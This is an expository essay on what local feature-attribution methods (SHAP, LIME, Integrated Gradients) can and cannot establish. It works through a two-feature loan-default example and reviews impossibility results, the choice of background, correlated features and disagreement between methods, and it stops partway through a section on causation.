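# What local feature-attribution explanations cannot establish: causes, the right target, unbiased data and safe behaviour overall

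## How a local feature attribution is computed, and what it is computed from

A local feature attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, that divides a single prediction of a machine-learning model among the features. Suppose a bank's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 50 per cent, against an average of 15.5 per cent. An attribution might assign 25 points of the difference to a missed payment and 9.5 points to a short account history. Analysts produce such lists for credit scores, medical classifications and other predictions, and pass them to the caseworkers, clinicians, auditors and supervisors who have to judge the decision or the model. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, counted the stars that users had given ten explanation packages on GitHub, and found that two methods, SHAP and LIME,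 had the most. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, cite Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act as a legal right to an explanation, and doubt that current methods of this kind would be appropriate under it.

People who read an attribution usually want to know more than how it divides a prediction among the input features. With a loan model, for example, they want to know whether missed payments lead to default, whether default is the right thing to predict, and whether the records behind the model were sound. How far an attribution can help answer these questions depends on what it is computed from, and the computation is simple enough to follow by hand.

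### The model, the case and the background

A predictive model is a function, f, that takes the values of features (such as income, age and number of late payments) and returns a number, the prediction. A learning algorithm produces f by fitting it to past cases with recorded outcomes. After training, the model in use is just this function, and the attribution methods below take it as given.

The loan example has two features. Let A be 1 if the applicant has missed a payment and 0 if not, and let B be 1 if the account history is short and 0 if it is long. The predicted risk of default is

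$$f(A,B) = 0.05 + 0.20A + 0.10B + 0.15AB.$$

An applicant with neither a missed payment nor a short history gets 0.05. A missed payment alone raises the prediction to 0.25, and a short history alone raises it to 0.15. An applicant with both gets 0.50, not the 0.35 that the two separate increases would give, because the last term adds 0.15 only when both are present.

Whether a prediction of 0.50 is high depends on what it is compared with. The method compares it with the predictions for a collection of cases called the background distribution, or baseline. In practice, as *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) describes it, this is a finite list of equally weighted cases. Analysts commonly use the training data. In the loan example, one background applicant in five has missed a payment, half have a short history, and the two facts are independent. The average prediction over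 this background is 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.015 = 0.155. For the applicant with both a missed payment and a short history, the attribution therefore has to account for a gap of 0.50 − 0.155 = 0.345.

### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory. Lloyd Shapley worked out the rule in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among partners whose contributions depend on who else takes part. SHAP treats the features as the partners and the prediction as the proceeds.

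The first step is to calculate what the model would predict, on average, if only some of the features were known. A set of known features is called a coalition, S. Its value, v(S), is the average prediction when the known features are held at the applicant's values and the others are filled in from the background cases. Another convention averages only over background cases that share the known values, which gives different answers when features are correlated. The value v is the background average when no features are known and the model's prediction for the applicant when all of them are.

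Now reveal the features one at a time, in some order, and note how much v moves at each step. The movement when feature i appears is its marginal contribution. It depends on what was already known, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. For d features, numbered in a set N, this gives the Shapley formula:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

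The term in brackets is the marginal contribution of feature i to the coalition S. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random ordering of the features.

With two features there are only two orders. If A alone is known, the value is 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.075 = 0.375. If B alone is known, it is 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.22. So:

- Reveal A, then B. The prediction goes from 0.155 to 0.375 to 0.50. A contributes 0.22 and B contributes 0.125.
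- Reveal B, then A. It goes from 0.155 to 0.22 to 0.50. B contributes 0.065 and A contributes 0.28.

The average for A is 0.25 and for B it is 0.095. Together they make 0.345, the whole of the gap.

The number of coalitions doubles with each added feature. Exact calculation is generally out of reach beyond about twenty features, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026). Software therefore has to sample the orders or coalitions, or use the model's structure. TreeSHAP, for example, quickly computes the exact values for tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees.

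There is another way to reach the same two numbers, and it makes the role of the background easier to see. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) contains a proof that SHAP values for a background are the average of the SHAP values against each background case taken singly. The loan background holds four kinds of applicant:

| Comparison applicant | Share of background | Prediction | Gap to 0.50 | Credited to A | Credited to B |
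|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither mark | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.275 | 0.175 |
| Missed payment only | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Short history only | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Both marks | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.155 | 0.345 | 0.25 | 0.095 |

When the applicant is compared with someone who has also missed a payment, the missed payment gets an attribution of zero. If the bank had used only such people as the background, A would have received 0 and B 0.125, for the same applicant and the same model.

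The choice of background also changes attributions on real data. In *Do not explain without context*, Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) trained a credit model on ten variables and explained one applicant against three backgrounds: all customers, those who had repaid, and those who had defaulted. Monthly income was the most important variable in the first two comparisons. Against the defaulters, the number of payments more than 90 days late and the use of revolving credit mattered more, and the contribution of revolving credit changed sign. Each attribution was correct for its own comparison. The choice does not always matter this much. *RelShap* (2026) treats its effect as negligible as long as the reference data and the training data follow the same distribution.

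### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took a different route. Their method, LIME, makes altered copies of the case, runs the model on each copy, gives more weight to the copies that resemble the original, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The coefficients of the linear model are the attribution. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

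$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g),$$

where the first term measures how badly g matches f on the altered copies, π is the weighting by closeness to the case x, and Ω is a penalty that keeps g short enough to read.

For the loan applicant, four copies cover every possibility: one with both features unchanged, one with the missed payment removed, one with the history lengthened, and one with both changes. The model's predictions for them are 0.50, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.05. If the weight halves with each feature changed, the copies count 1, ½, ½ and ¼, and the best-fitting linear model has coefficients of 0.30 for A and 0.20 for B. Neither matches SHAP's value. The coefficients also depend on the weighting: they approach 0.35 and 0.25 if the weight falls very steeply with each change, and are 0.275 and 0.175 if all four copies count equally.

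The standard LIME software for tabular data cuts each numerical feature into bins (four by default), draws artificial cases from the bins at random, and records which features of each artificial case fall in the same bin as the original (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*). Its output therefore concerns ranges, such as "income between these two figures", whereas SHAP's concerns exact values. Garreau and von Luxburg also prove that a coefficient can be zero for some settings of the bandwidth, the number that controls how fast the weights fall off. The bins and the sampling rule determine which alternatives the case is compared with, as the background distribution does in SHAP.

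### Integrated Gradients

Neural networks allow a third method. Their output has a gradient, meaning a rate at which the prediction changes as each feature moves a little. It would be natural to use the gradient at the case itself as the attribution, but a network can flatten out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1 and stays level from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline input x′ to the case x:

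$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

For images, the baseline is often a black picture. In practice, the software evaluates the gradient at between 20 and 300 points on the line and sums the results.

The loan formula also has a gradient if A and B can take values between 0 and 1. The gradient for A is 0.20 + 0.15B, which averages 0.275 along the path from the applicant with neither mark, where A and B rise together from 0 to 1. The same calculation for B gives 0.175. If the path starts instead at the background averages, A = 0.2 and B = 0.5, Integrated Gradients gives 0.25 for A and 0.095 for B, exactly the SHAP values.

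The methods agree there because the formula is simple. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan give an example where they disagree, in which the model outputs the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is zero for both, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input with the value 1, since that input sets the output. The Shapley rule gives each input half. The researchers write that it seems "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

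### Completeness and linearity

Two properties recur wherever people discuss these methods. Completeness means that the attributions sum to the prediction minus the average background prediction:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

SHAP attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the background average, because the steps from the average to the prediction cover that whole difference in whatever order the features are added. Integrated Gradients attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's output for a single baseline input. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change. LIME attributions do not, in general, add up to the prediction in this way. In the loan example, the fitted linear model predicts 0.483 for the applicant while the real model predicts 0.50,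 and nothing in the method forces the two to match.

Linearity means that when a model is a sum of parts, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions in the parts. The loan model splits into a scorecard, 0.05 + 0.20A + 0.10B, and an extra term for the combination, 0.15AB. SHAP gives A 0.16 and B 0.05 for the scorecard, and 0.09 and 0.045 for the extra term. These add up to the original attributions, 0.25 for A and 0.095 for B. Integrated Gradients is also linear, and Garreau and von Luxburg show that default LIME is linear on tabular data when the user turns off feature selection.

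Completeness appeals to anyone who has to sign off a decision, because it means that the attributions account for the whole score. But it constrains only their sum, so a method could assign the entire 0.345 to B and still be complete.

### What the division establishes

SHAP avoids that arbitrariness by adding conditions. Interchangeable features must receive equal credit (symmetry), a feature that never changes the value of any coalition must receive none, and the division must be complete and linear. Shapley proved that exactly one rule meets all four conditions, and the loan example shows why. Of the gap of 0.345, A alone contributes 0.22 and B alone contributes 0.065. The remaining 0.06 appears only when both are known. It belongs to neither feature more than the other, so symmetry splits it equally, giving A 0.22 + 0.03 = 0.25 and B 0.065 + 0.03 = 0.095. Larger models break up into pieces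 of the same kind, one for each possible combination of features.

Lundberg and Lee derived a similar result for attributions from three conditions of their own, and a thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), proves a version that also includes a symmetry condition. These theorems don't determine what each coalition is worth, so some users are wrong to take them as proof that SHAP is the one correct explanation. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019), Sundararajan and Najmi object that coalition values can be assigned in several ways, with very different results, which in their view leaves the uniqueness result "meaningless". That is too harsh, because the theorem does single out one division once the values are chosen.

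The applicant's attribution shows that this one prediction is 34.5 points above the average for this background. If we fill in unknown features from the background and average over orders, 25 of those points go to the missed payment and 9.5 to the short history. Under that convention, the split is exact as long as the calculation is exact.

Other conventions give different divisions. For this same applicant, LIME produced 0.30 and 0.20, and Integrated Gradients from a clean record produced 0.275 and 0.175, both computed correctly. Explanations can also differ widely on real tasks. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical ordering of the features. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied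 Statistics*, conclude that these methods cannot all be formalising the everyday question "which features are important?", because then they would converge. That seems right, and it is a reason to name the convention when reporting the numbers. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for doing so.

### Three inputs

Everything in the SHAP calculation came from three places: the model f, the case x and the background distribution, call it D. Sundararajan and Najmi list the same three inputs when they define the method. Bordt and colleagues generalise the point. On their definition an explanation is a "statistic of a function", a rule that takes a function, a distribution and a data point and returns a short list of numbers, and they count SHAP and LIME among the examples. One can write

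$$\phi = \Phi(f, x, D).$$

A rule of this kind gives the same attribution in any two situations that share the model, the case and the background, whatever else differs between them. An attribution therefore cannot settle a question whose answer differs between two such situations.

Two hypothetical lenders use the same loan formula to assess the same applicant, and their applicant pools are identical. At the first, missed payments lead to late fees that push people into default. At the second, job losses cause both the missed payments and the defaults, and the fees are trivial. The first lender records a default when a payment is ninety days late, the second only when it sells the debt to a collector. The first learned its formula from loans made to everyone who applied, while the second has outcomes only for people a loan officer approved. The attributions are 0.25 and 0.095 at both lenders,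 because the calculation doesn't use any of the information that differs between them.

Two such different histories would end in exactly the same formula only by coincidence, but the argument holds even if such coincidences are rare. A reviewer with one attribution has no second lender to compare it with, so they have to ask which histories are compatible with its numbers, and all the histories described above are.

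The analyst also chooses the method, the bandwidth in LIME, the path in Integrated Gradients and the number of samples. These choices change the numbers, as the loan example showed, but they are settings of the rule Φ rather than a fourth input, and knowing them gives a reviewer no information about borrowers. The scale of the output matters too. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that explaining the same model as a probability, as log-odds (a rescaled probability) or as a yes-or-no decision can change which feature comes out as most important, and even the signs. If the bank rejects everyone above a risk of 0.30 and asks for an explanation of the rejection, A gets 0.60 and B gets 0.30. Here the analyst has in effect replaced one f with another. A few methods for neural networks also use the network's internal wiring, which is still part of the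 model, so two networks with identical outputs can receive different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to avoid this dependence, and LIME and the general form of SHAP only query the model from outside.

The background data are often the training data, but only the feature columns enter the averaging. The recorded outcomes, in the column that shows who defaulted, are not used in it. Tabular LIME uses even less of the training set. Garreau and von Luxburg show that it takes only the edges of the bins and the mean and variance within each bin.

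The outcomes did shape f, and so, indirectly, did whatever caused them. But these influences reach the attribution only through f, which does not reliably reveal them. Salih and colleagues trained four kinds of model on the same 1,500 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health database, to recognise those who had suffered a heart attack. The four models were about equally accurate. Yet in LIME's explanations for the same person, alcohol consumption counted towards a heart attack for two of the models and against it for the other two. The difference came from the models, since the people, their records and the causes of their illness were the same throughout.

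The model's behaviour over all its inputs needs a different argument. The attribution is calculated from the model f, but the calculation produces only a few numbers, too few to describe how f behaves on every input.

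## What an attribution says about how the model would respond to a change

SHAP assigned 0.25 to the loan applicant's missed payment, out of a predicted risk of 0.50. If the same applicant had a clean payment record but still had a short history, the model would predict a risk of 0.15, which is 0.35 lower. Subtracting the SHAP value from the original prediction would incorrectly give 0.25.

Both figures are correct. The 0.35 is the model response, which is the change in the output when one input value changes and the rest stay fixed. It depends on two predictions, one for the applicant as they are and one for the same applicant without the missed payment. The SHAP value depends on the whole background. One background applicant in five has also missed a payment, and swapping in that person's payment record changes nothing, so the averaging keeps only four-fifths of any effect. When the short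 history is known, that gives 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28. When the history is unknown, half of the histories filled in from the background are long. A missed payment matters less with a long history, so the average over the two orders falls to 0.25.

For the short history, the attribution is 0.095 and the response is 0.25. Suppose the bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.30. A caseworker who mistakes the attribution for the response subtracts 0.095 from 0.50, expects a score of about 0.40 once the history is longer, and tells the applicant that waiting won't help. But the model would return a score of 0.25, so the applicant could miss out on a loan the bank would have approved.

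The two quantities are equal if the background is a single person who differs from the applicant in one feature. If that person has a short history and no missed payment, the applicant's missed payment gets an attribution of exactly 0.35. But that attribution is just one prediction minus another, so the Shapley formula isn't needed to compute it. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) makes the same distinction between explaining a prediction relative to a background and explaining the move from one input to another, and proposes a separate method for the second.

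### Different responses, same attribution

Anyone who has the loan formula can calculate the response directly. A reviewer often has only the attributions, and it is difficult to tell from them even whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the prediction. A model with a single feature is enough to show the difficulty.

Suppose a lender predicts default from the share of their credit limit that a customer is using. Half the background customers use 20 per cent and half use 80 per cent. The applicant uses 50 per cent. Here are four models the lender might have, each running in straight lines between the points shown:

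| Model | 20% | 40% | 50% (applicant) | 60% | 80% | Background average | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising near the applicant | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Falling near the applicant | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Flat near the applicant | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Rising, then level | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |

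With one feature, completeness requires the SHAP value to equal the prediction minus the background average. This value is 0.10 for the first three models, but if the applicant borrows a little more, the first model's prediction rises, the second's falls and the third's does not change. The fourth model behaves exactly like the first between 40 and 60 per cent, but its SHAP value is zero. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of 20 per cent, gives 0.10 for all four.

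### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in final form in 2024) that the difficulty is general, not limited to these four contrived curves. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

They treat the user's problem as a hypothesis test. The user wants to know how the model behaves as feature j moves within some distance δ of its current value, with the other features fixed. The null and alternative hypotheses are two candidate behaviours. For example, the null might be that the output decreases as the feature increases, and the alternative that the output increases too. The user may use any rule to decide from the attributions whether to reject the null. The rule can be random, so in general it gives a probability of rejecting.

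Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Its specificity is the probability of keeping the null when the null is true, and its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting the null when the alternative is true. Bilodeau and colleagues take the worst case for each, over all models that show the behaviour in question. Somebody who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of 50 per cent. Somebody who always rejects has a sensitivity of 100 per cent and a specificity of zero. Guessing can trade one against the other, but the sum stays at 100 per cent. For complete and linear methods, the theorem is

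$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

so no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee more than guessing does. A rule that catches 90 per cent of the rising models, whichever they are, will wrongly reject the null at least 90 per cent of the time for some falling one.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature can take values on both sides of its current value, and some of the background lies outside the range the user is asking about. If the background is the training data, one training case outside that range is enough. Second, for any behaviour near the case, the class of possible models includes models that behave that way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks with the common ReLU activation, whose outputs are piecewise linear, meet this condition.

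The proof works in the same way as the table. Take models that are sums of one-feature functions. Linearity means that the attribution for feature j depends only on its own function, and completeness then fixes it:

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)].$$

The function can behave in any way inside the range. Outside it, we can choose the slope freely, and changing that slope changes the background average without affecting anything near the case. We can therefore choose a slope that gives the attribution any value we want. This lets us construct two models with the same attribution, one with the falling behaviour and one with the rising behaviour. Because the user sees identical attributions for the two models, they must reject the null with the same probability, h, for both. Sensitivity is then at most h and specificity at most 1 − h, as the theorem states.

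The result is stronger than the obvious point that any short summary of a complicated function will be the same for some pairs of functions. For any difference in behaviour that the user cares about, there are two models that differ in exactly that respect and share an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues apply this result to two common tasks. One is recourse, where a person wants to know which way to move a feature to get a better outcome. The other is finding spurious features, for instance by checking whether an X-ray classifier reacts to a watermark on the image.

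The theorem limits what a user can infer from attribution methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, as SHAP does. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

These methods still fail when the question is limited to very small changes, because the background average still depends on predictions far from the case. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient at the case, by contrast, perfectly separates sensitive from insensitive models when the change is small enough. In the table, the gradient at 50 per cent is positive, negative, zero and positive, which is right for all four models. LIME is not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it either. For the loan applicant, its coefficients approach the true responses of 0.35 and 0.25 when its weighting is very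 local.

### From the worst case to ordinary models

A defender of SHAP can fairly object that all this concerns the worst case over a very rich class of models. A lender has one model, which came out of a training procedure and real data, and it may never look like the second row of the table. The theorem can't exclude that, as Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge. Nor does it hold for linear models, which are too simple to meet the second assumption. For a linear model with coefficients β, the SHAP value is

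$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i]),$$

and dividing by the distance from the background average recovers the coefficient. The scorecard part of the loan model gave the missed payment 0.16, and 0.16 divided by 0.8 is the 0.20 in the formula.

This exception is of limited use because the reviewer has to know that the model is linear, and somebody who knows that can usually read the coefficients directly. The sign of the attribution can also mislead on its own. If an applicant earns less than average, income makes a positive contribution to their risk, even though more income would lower it.

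The proof leaves two further gaps. It covers only the version of SHAP that fills in unknown features independently of the known ones, and Bilodeau and colleagues conjecture a similar result for the other version. It also doesn't cover tree ensembles, which many lenders use, because their output changes in steps rather than slopes and so violates the second assumption as written. This second gap looks harmless, since one could rebuild the four models in the table out of steps.

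How often do attributions mislead for less exotic models? Bilodeau and colleagues work out one case in which the model is

$$f(x) = a x^n - x,$$

with n at least 2 and a drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. For the input x = 1 and a baseline in which the average of Xⁿ lies between ½ and 1, the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope between a quarter and a half of the time. (The proof also uses a baseline that averages zero, a condition missing from the statement of the result.) With n = 2, a = 1 and an average square of 0.6, for example, the attribution is −0.6, yet the output goes up when x does.

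They also ran experiments on networks trained on five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random starts and explained 20 test cases. To find out how a network responded to a change, they made 20 copies of a case with one feature shifted by up to a tenth of its range in either direction, and ran the network on the copies. They then checked whether the attributions could predict if the output was higher on average when the feature went up than when it went down, and if the output varied unusually much.

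SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods (the gradient, an averaged gradient called SmoothGrad, and LIME) did much better on some of the tabular tasks but failed on others, and Bilodeau and colleagues see no way to know in advance whether they will work. On images, every method was near chance. The tabular results matter more, because the image features were single pixels and few people want to know what happens when one pixel gets slightly brighter.

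The first of these tests is flawed because it counts a high attribution as evidence that raising the feature raises the output. The formula for linear models shows that this is wrong whenever the case lies below the background average, even if the model is perfectly linear and the feature's true effect can be worked out from the attribution. This may be why Integrated Gradients did better in the experiments with a baseline of minimum values than with a baseline of averages, since no case lies below the minimum. Bilodeau and colleagues defend the test on the ground that published work uses attributions in this way. That is reasonable, but it means the experiment tests a common way of reading attributions, and some of the failure might disappear with a better one. The theorem doesn't have this weakness, because it covers any rule for reading them.

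### What a zero means

A model's prediction can change with a feature whose attribution is zero. The fourth model in the table has an attribution of zero, but its prediction climbs from 0.20 to 0.40 around the applicant. People often read an attribution of zero as showing that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a 2021 study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, in which Liu and colleagues concluded that criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of survival.

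Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, set out which inferences about irrelevant features are valid. On their strictest definition for a prediction function, a feature is irrelevant if the output never depends on it, whatever the other features are. Integrated Gradients gives such a feature a score of zero, because its gradient is zero all along the path. But a score of zero doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant, because positive gradients on one part of the path can cancel negative gradients on another. A Shapley value can also be zero through cancellation, when a feature raises the value of some coalitions and lowers that of others. Raskutti and colleagues make this point about causal Shapley values, a variant that fills in the unknown features by simulating interventions, and add that they are not claiming such cancellation is common in practice.

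One kind of cancellation must be common. In a linear model, if an applicant's income is exactly average, the comparisons with richer and poorer customers cancel out, and the attribution for income is zero however large its coefficient. An applicant near the average gets an attribution near zero. So a small attribution for income may mean only that this person's income is ordinary.

Only a non-zero attribution supports a conclusion about whether the model uses a feature. If the calculation is exact and fills in unknown features independently of the known ones, a feature the model ignores always gets zero, so a non-zero value shows that the model uses the feature somewhere among the points compared. For sampling methods, the value must also be larger than the noise. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) includes a control for this noise, rerunning the same method on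 the same unchanged cases with different random seeds.

Gradients also produce misleading zeros. Raskutti and colleagues explained a network's predictions for ten images of the digit 0, the five it classified with the most confidence and the five with the least. For the images it classified correctly, the gradient was close to zero almost everywhere because the output had levelled off. These gradients correctly describe the effect of tiny changes to the image, but they don't show how the output would respond to larger ones.

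### Correlated features

Even a non-zero value can mislead if the software uses the other convention for filling in unknown features. The two conventions assign different values to a coalition S. The marginal value, which the loan example used, takes the unknown features from the background without regard to the known ones:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

Here the bar marks the features outside S. The conditional value averages only over cases that share the known values:

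$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

The marginal and conditional versions of Shapley values agree when the features are independent. When the features are correlated, the conditional version can give credit to a feature that the model never uses.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) has an example with two binary features, completed here with numbers. The model returns 1 for applicants who rent their home and 0 for those who own it. The data also record whether the applicant is under thirty, which the model ignores. Half the applicants rent, half are under thirty, and nine in ten are either renters under thirty or owners thirty or older. For a renter under thirty, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, so the attribution divides the difference of 0.5 between the two features.

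Under the marginal convention, learning the applicant's age does not change the expected prediction, so renting gets the whole 0.5. Under the conditional convention, learning that the applicant is under thirty raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 0.9, because most people under thirty rent. Age contributes 0.4 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. Averaging the two gives 0.2 for age and leaves 0.3 for renting, even though changing the applicant's age in the model's input would not change the prediction.

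Some researchers regard this as a merit. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the argument that crediting such features can help expose proxies, as in redlining, where lenders used neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. An auditor looking for proxies may well want to know whether a model's predictions carry information about age. But that depends on both the data and the model, and knowing it does not show how the model would respond to a change in age.

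The marginal convention also has a drawback. It combines the applicant's known values with other people's values for the rest, and when features are correlated, some of the combinations are impossible. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) traces this problem to the assumption of independence. For example, a background case might supply a thirty-year credit history for an applicant aged 22. The model still returns a number for this person, which is averaged with the others even though no training case constrained it.

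Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that the right choice between the marginal and conditional conventions depends on the application. They tested both on credit risk and biological discovery, and a different one performed better in each. The marginal convention is better for a reviewer who wants to know how the model responds, since it at least assigns zero to features the model ignores. It is also much easier to compute, according to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), and most SHAP software uses it. Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP with the conditional convention but used the marginal one in their own experiments, so the name SHAP alone does not show which convention produced a given set of numbers.

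Neither marginal nor conditional SHAP consistently ranks two near-duplicate features by importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) extends a proof of unstable rankings from marginal to conditional SHAP, for correlated features with equal effects. In its simulations, the order of two such features flipped about half the time under both SHAP settings tested, though the setting used for conditional SHAP only approximates it.

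### When methods disagree

Since each method has blind spots, one precaution is to run several and see whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools at work. Twenty-two said they almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had run into disagreements. They counted methods as disagreeing when the top features differed, the features were ranked in a different order, or the same feature had opposite signs. They did not count differences in the raw numbers, which nearly all of them thought could not be compared between methods. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

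Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into six measures of agreement and used them to compare six methods across eight models and four datasets. The methods often disagreed, across types of model and data. They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, the participant either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

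More recent work still finds such conflicts. *XALIGN* (2026) reports that TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP (a sampling version of SHAP) and LIME sometimes assign different directions or sizes to the same range of a feature's values, in case studies that include German credit data. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* used KernelSHAP and LIME on the same 120 cases to test whether changing how the data represented age shifted the attribution for age. The shift was larger than the method's own sampling noise in all six conditions with KernelSHAP, but in only two with LIME on its raw scale.

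Much of this disagreement is unsurprising because the methods compute different things, as they did for the loan applicant. Raskutti and colleagues argue that analysts should not swap methods, or test them against each other, unless the methods are known to address the same notion of relevance. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) distinguishes disagreement between methods from the disagreement that arises when one method explains several equally accurate models. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, found an average correlation of only 0.52 between the attributions for networks trained with different random seeds. Those networks may themselves differ, and each attribution could be accurate for its own network.

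Agreement between two attribution methods cannot by itself show that either is faithful to the model, as *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) cautions. *XALIGN* is less cautious and treats agreement as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP should agree if they use the same convention and background, because they calculate the same quantity in different ways. For the first three models in the table, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give exactly 0.10, even though the models respond to the same change in three different ways.

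### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can run a model can easily find out how it responds to a change by changing the input and looking at the output. For the loan applicant, this takes two extra predictions, one without the missed payment and one with a longer history. For a feature with many possible values, an analyst can plot the prediction for one case against the feature's value, producing an individual conditional expectation curve.

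Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach and calculate how many queries it needs. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output ever moves by at least ε as one feature varies over a range of length δ, and suppose the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature. If the output does move by ε at some point, it must also have moved at least a little at every value within ε/L of that point, because it can't jump. So a randomly chosen value in the range has a chance of about 2ε/(Lδ) of revealing the change. With n random queries, the test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

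$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With L = 1, a range of 5 per cent and a change in output of 1 per cent, five queries are enough for a sensitivity above 90 per cent. If the output changes only at the very edge of the range, half of the values that would reveal the change fall outside the range, and eleven queries are needed.

The number of queries needed grows quickly when several features may have to change together, because the fraction 2ε/(Lδ) is then raised to the power of the number of features. For ten features, such as ten pixels in a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 queries (the formula gives about 22,000). For twenty features, it would be about 210 million. The edge problem also gets worse. If the sensitive region lies in a corner of the ten-feature range, the number of queries rises from thousands to more than 20 million. Bilodeau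 and colleagues prove that no querying strategy can do much better in the worst case without further knowledge of the model. The guarantee also requires a known limit on how fast the output can change, which tree ensembles lack because their outputs jump.

Most questions from caseworkers and applicants are much smaller than this. They concern one or two features and a handful of realistic values, so a few dozen predictions will answer them exactly. The obstacle is more often lack of access to the model. A reviewer inside the bank can ask for the extra predictions, but an applicant who receives only a letter with two attributions cannot work them out.

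## Why an attribution does not turn a correlation into a cause

Removing the missed payment lowers the loan applicant's predicted risk of default from 0.50 to 0.15. Even if we know everything about the model, this drop does not establish that the applicant would have been less likely to default if they had made the payment, because that is a claim about the applicant rather than the model.

The two lenders described earlier use the same formula, but their customers default for different reasons. At the high-fee lender, late fees push some people who forget a payment into default. At the low-fee lender, job loss causes the defaults, and we assume that every customer who loses their job misses a payment and nobody else does. If each lender had given the applicant a payment holiday, there would have been no payment to miss, and both models would have received a clean record and returned 0.15.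 That estimate is right at the high-fee lender, because the applicant never has to pay the late fees. At the low-fee lender, the applicant is still out of work, and the true risk is still 0.50.

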